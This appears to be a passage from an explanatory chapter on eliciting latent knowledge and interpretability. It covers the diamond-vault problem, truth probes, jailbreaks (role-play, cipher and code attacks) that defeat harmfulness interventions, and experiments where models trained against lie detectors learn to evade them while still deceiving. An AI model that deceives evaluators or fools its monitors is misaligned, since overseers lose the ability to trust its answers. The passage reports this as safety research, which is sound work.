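Steering doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the second entry. Subtracting (2, 2) from the first state gives (−1, −1), which changes the answer from "there" to "gone". The entry for the diamond's location had no effect on the answer, yet a developer would expect the same change from a direction for the location. The same model will output "there" when given the photograph.

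One correctly labelled example of the photograph would reveal the problem. But a person who labels it from the camera image will write "there", so training will favour the evaluator's belief over the truth.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of model. A direct translator answers from its own picture of the situation, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude and gives that as its answer. If the human labels contain no mistakes, the two give the same answers throughout training.

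### What correct feedback can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this. It defines a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed. A model with a wrong belief can therefore be honest without being truthful. If a model is capable enough and in a position to work out the answer, its honest answer is also the true one, so rewarding true answers looks like a reasonable way to get honest ones.

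The theorem describes two cases in which this can fail. In the first, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method has no bias toward any of the models that do equally well in training. The method may then produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict. In the second, the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn their pattern. Every fully capable model will then predict the evaluator's verdict, because copying the mistakes gets more reward than answering honestly.

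The title is stronger than the theorem. Friedl and colleagues prove that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty. They don't show that honesty is unlikely. Real training methods tend to favour some models over others that score equally well, and nobody has shown that they favour models that predict the evaluator. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine hidden states.

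Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to make training prefer the direct translator. They played a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a conceivable case where it fails:

- **Penalise complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a model of a person, while a direct translator only has to look up the answer. But a larger AI may represent the world in ever more detail, so translation can become more complicated while the model of the person stays the same size.
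- **Penalise computation.** Looking up an answer should take less work than simulating a person's reasoning. This fails in a similar way if the AI's own model is very large and the human reasoning needed in training is fairly easy.
- **Penalise reliance on late results.** The AI should know about a theft before it has worked out what the camera will show. But a careful thief tampers with the camera first, so the AI may know what people will believe before it knows whether the thief will go through with it.

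These are worst-case arguments. A method that fails in a conceivable case could still work on most real models, which would make it very useful for controlling today's language models.

### When the model's concepts differ from ours

The model in the table had an entry for whether the diamond was there, but a real model may have no such entry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

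Christiano and colleagues call the purest form of this problem ontology identification. Suppose the AI tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". A translator for this case is easy to describe. It searches all the points for the diamond and reports which of the three categories its position falls into. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's quantities match no concept a person would recognise. They were unsure whether this made up 50 or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of getting models to report what they know.

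John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this difficulty also applies to human values. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who infers hidden quantities from what she sees and whose values depend on those quantities. For example, a person might pay a company to engrave her name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. She cares whether the name is really there, even though she will never find out. An AI that only had to make her believe the name was there could leave it off.

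To satisfy a person's values themselves, an AI has to identify what her concepts refer to, and some of them may refer to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses her model of the world, but a more accurate model may not include ghosts.

Probably the strongest objection came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that a highly capable AI will understand English, so people can specify a concept by describing it. Wentworth replied that the AI may well contain the right variable, but people still have to make the training signal refer to it. For example, an AI rewarded whenever someone presses a button can understand a request for a power plant perfectly and still hide the plant's side effects until someone has pressed the button.

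Language models have since made the objection more persuasive, because they handle words like "diamond" well. But Wentworth's reply still matters, because the variable a word refers to may not be the one a developer needs. In Claude, for example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model said about a passage, but not the language it wrote in.

Abram Demski, a researcher, added that no outside formula should decide what happens to concepts like "ghost". People revise such concepts all the time, and he thought an AI should learn which revisions they would endorse. This is sensible, but it makes the target harder to test, since a probe can't be scored against a concept people are still revising.

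Automating the search for the right mapping may also be impossible. *implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that starts from easy questions and reliably answers a few harder ones. One could apparently run it again with the new answers, and keep going until it answered nearly everything. This seems a lot to get from a limited set of human labels. The essay gives no formal proof of impossibility, so for now the argument is only a reason for suspicion.

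### The case for shared concepts

Wentworth also gave the best-known argument for optimism, in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Neural networks trained to predict things often have a simple variable for a concept like "tree", sometimes a single neuron or direction. A model could lack such a variable and still contain all the facts about a forest's trees, for example by simulating every molecule in the forest.

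Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of one part of the world that helps to predict distant parts. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference a hundred metres away, but knowing that it is a tree helps to predict what other trees are like. No realistic system can track every molecule, so the same summaries should be useful to any good predictor. Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values.

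Wentworth was less confident that training would make use of a model's existing representation of human values. Human feedback is only a proxy for what people value, and he hoped that the model would use this representation to fit the feedback. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to point to the representation, but too noisy for the model to learn how evaluators produce the feedback. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent even if the representation exists, and at about 10 percent overall.

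These numbers are one person's guesses from 2020. The argument is fairly convincing for trees but much less so for values or honesty. A summary's usefulness depends on what the system has to predict. A model trained on human text has to predict what people will say is harmful, and may gain little from also tracking what actually harms them.

If the hypothesis is right, different models should at least form similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models' concepts are becoming more similar. They compared vision and language models by checking whether each model placed the same items close together, and found that better language models were more similar to the vision models. But the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether this counted as strong or weak.

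In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that larger networks score higher on such measures partly because of their size. When the team corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data also learn different features, which is further evidence against the hypothesis, though it may reflect the autoencoders more than the models.

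Even strong agreement between models would not solve the diamond problem, because models that learn from much the same text could all share the same representation of what people believe and all be wrong about the photograph.

### The search for a truth direction

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, they gave the model one version with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, using the loss:

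loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes the probe for giving every statement a probability of 50 percent. On average, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, though it was trained without labels.

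Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues explained in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) why this does not single out knowledge. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It would give "Yes" a probability of 1 if the question mentions a banana and 0 if it doesn't, and do the reverse for "No". The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

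The problem also occurred in experiments. When the researchers added a random word to the end of each prompt, the method often found a probe for that word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often found a probe for her opinion. The evaluator's belief about the diamond is as consistent as the truth, so this loss doesn't distinguish them.

More encouraging evidence came from Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could usually still read the correct answer when it was present, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the accuracy lost on prompts with the name, or 75 percent on questions harder than the ones used to train it. But the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves,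 so this is an easier case than the vault.

Work since then has focused on whether a truth direction found on one kind of statement works on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that it does in more capable models. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on their negations and logical combinations, and on question answering. The paper warns that the probes may measure something other than truth, and it didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

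*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by contrast, found that probes transferred poorly between tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. That is an exaggeration, because a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas random directions would be almost perpendicular. Two probes with a similarity of 0.3 have a good deal in common, but evidently not enough for one to work well on the other's task.

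What a probe detects can also depend on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost always wrong, rating true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers were accurate on both. The early layers may represent whether words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are, rather than whether the statement is true. That association would be present both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have called this a truth direction.

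*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile these results, which is that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one or a few. Ordinary probes transferred well between most domains, but they failed on sycophantic lies and on lies in settings where a false answer is expected. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so some general directions exist.

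Failing on sycophancy is especially bad because a sycophantic model says what the listener already believes, even when it is false. Training after pretraining made the problem worse by moving the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other types of lies. The remedy also requires labelled examples of each type, so a developer has to think of the types first.

The same paper found that narrow truth directions steered more effectively than general ones. A developer who picks the vector with the largest effect on her test will therefore tend to pick a narrow one. She may call it "honesty" and see factual answers clearly improve, while the model keeps flattering its users.

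Honesty also requires more than a representation of truth. A model could distinguish true from false statements perfectly and use that ability to lie well. Researchers often build an honesty vector from prompts that ask for honest or dishonest answers. The vector could represent an intention to say what the model believes, a plain and earnest style, or the fact that someone asked for honesty. Any of these would separate the two sets of prompts, but only the first would help when the model has a reason to deceive and nobody has mentioned honesty.

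### Harmfulness under changed inputs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tested whether interventions meant to act on harmfulness actually do so. They reasoned that an intervention that acts on harmfulness should still work when someone disguises a harmful request.

They trained interventions on 10,000 illegal requests with refusals and 60,000 helpful exchanges. Two of the methods learn their edits from the data: ReFT adjusts part of the hidden state, and LoFiT adds vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The researchers then tested plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some wrapped the request in role-play, a cipher or program code. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B:

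| Method | Plain requests | Average over six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 6.0% | 44.3% |
| LoFiT | 2.5% | 44.9% |
| CAST (adds a refusal vector when a condition is met) | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| ACE (an affine edit) | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Circuit breaker (sends harmful states elsewhere) | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| ReFT, with annotated training data | 0.7% | 22.4% |
| LoFiT, with annotated training data | 0.0% | 10.4% |

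The first three methods do very well on plain requests but fail on about two in five disguised ones. With ReFT, success ranged from 12.5 percent for one type of jailbreak to 83.0 percent for the code attack. Results for a Qwen model were similar. These interventions acted on something that accompanied harmfulness in ordinary requests but often did not in disguised ones.

ACE resisted the jailbreaks much better, but it clearly removed a lot besides harmfulness. It reduced the model's score on school mathematics to 7.3 percent, compared with about 55 percent for most of the other methods.

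For the last two rows, GPT-4o rewrote the refusals so that the model learned to name the harmful concepts in a request before declining it. Yang, Chen and colleagues believe that this gathers harmfulness into a simpler region of hidden-state space, which makes it easier to intervene on. Plots of the hidden states fit this explanation. But the retrained model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could improve its refusals even if the representation did not become simpler.

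The circuit breaker is awkward for the paper's argument because, without any annotations, it resisted jailbreaks better than the annotated versions of ReFT and LoFiT and kept its mathematics score. The researchers object that it responds to jailbreaks with incoherent text. This is a drawback in a product, but it doesn't show that the method targeted the wrong concept. However, the circuit breaker still let through 40 percent of the code attacks.

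The paper also includes a theorem that perfectly removing a nonlinear concept must destroy all other information. As worded, this is too strong. If one entry of the hidden state encoded harmfulness and another encoded an unrelated topic, setting the first to a constant would remove harmfulness and keep the topic.

The experiments are good evidence that several popular interventions failed to isolate harmfulness, but weaker evidence about whether the model has a usable representation of it. Ordinary refusal training has much the same problem, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no intervention, let through 17.7 percent of the jailbreaks.

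### Training against a reading

All these tests measure the model without changing it. A developer with a good deception probe will be tempted to train the model to keep the probe's reading low. The reading may then stop being informative, because the model can lower it without becoming less deceptive.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, *a* and *b*, and the model deceives its user when they add up to 3. The probe reads only *a*. Before the new training the state is (3, 0), so the probe catches every deception. If deception still earns reward, the training loss might be:

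loss = (*a* + *b* − 3)² + *a*²

The first term rewards deception and the second penalises the probe's reading. The minimum is at (0, 3), where the model deceives as much as before but the probe reads zero. Without the reward for deception, training would not favour this move, so the danger is greatest when the behaviour a developer wants to remove also raises the model's score.

The same can happen without any training of the model. An attacker can search for inputs that keep the reading low, as Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) did with jailbreaks. In their experiments, probes that had caught every harmful request could end up catching none, while 90 percent of the jailbreaks still worked. Similarly, if the vault's owners pick the AI's plan with the most reassuring answer about the diamond, they are searching for plans that fool whatever produces the answer.

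Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) trained language models using a lie detector that read the models' hidden states to help decide which answers to reward. With one reinforcement learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25 percent with realistic detectors, presumably because the model had less chance to find answers that evaded them.

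Training against a reading can therefore work, depending on how good the detector is and how strongly the training favours ways around it. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, and suggest research on using interpretability methods to provide feedback. That is reasonable, but training would then push the model to satisfy each reading used as feedback. Preventative steering with persona vectors avoids rewarding a low reading, though it can change other behaviour.

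### Measures kept out of training

One safeguard is to keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. A second probe trained on the same examples is a poor check because it can track the same wrong concept as the first. In the vault example, both probes could track what the evaluator believes. Retraining a probe on the finished model is more useful because it can detect a concept that has moved from *a* to *b*, but this still requires knowing which answers were deceptive.

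A better check uses cases where the concept and its likely rivals give different answers. The negated sentences did this for truth, and the jailbreaks for harmfulness. For the diamond, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person tamper with the camera and then label the result, since she knows what she did even if nobody else can see it. This would catch a model that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as the best human expert and reports only the kinds of tampering such an expert could discover.

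Another proposal is to compare a model's answers across many inputs. If the same tampering is obvious in one video and almost invisible in another, a model that reports it only in the first is probably predicting what people will notice. This method needs no label for the second video, but in 2021 it had not been tested.

A held-out measure also loses its value if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a deceptive model has a 5 percent chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If developers train ten such models independently and release any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, even though none of the models trained on the test.
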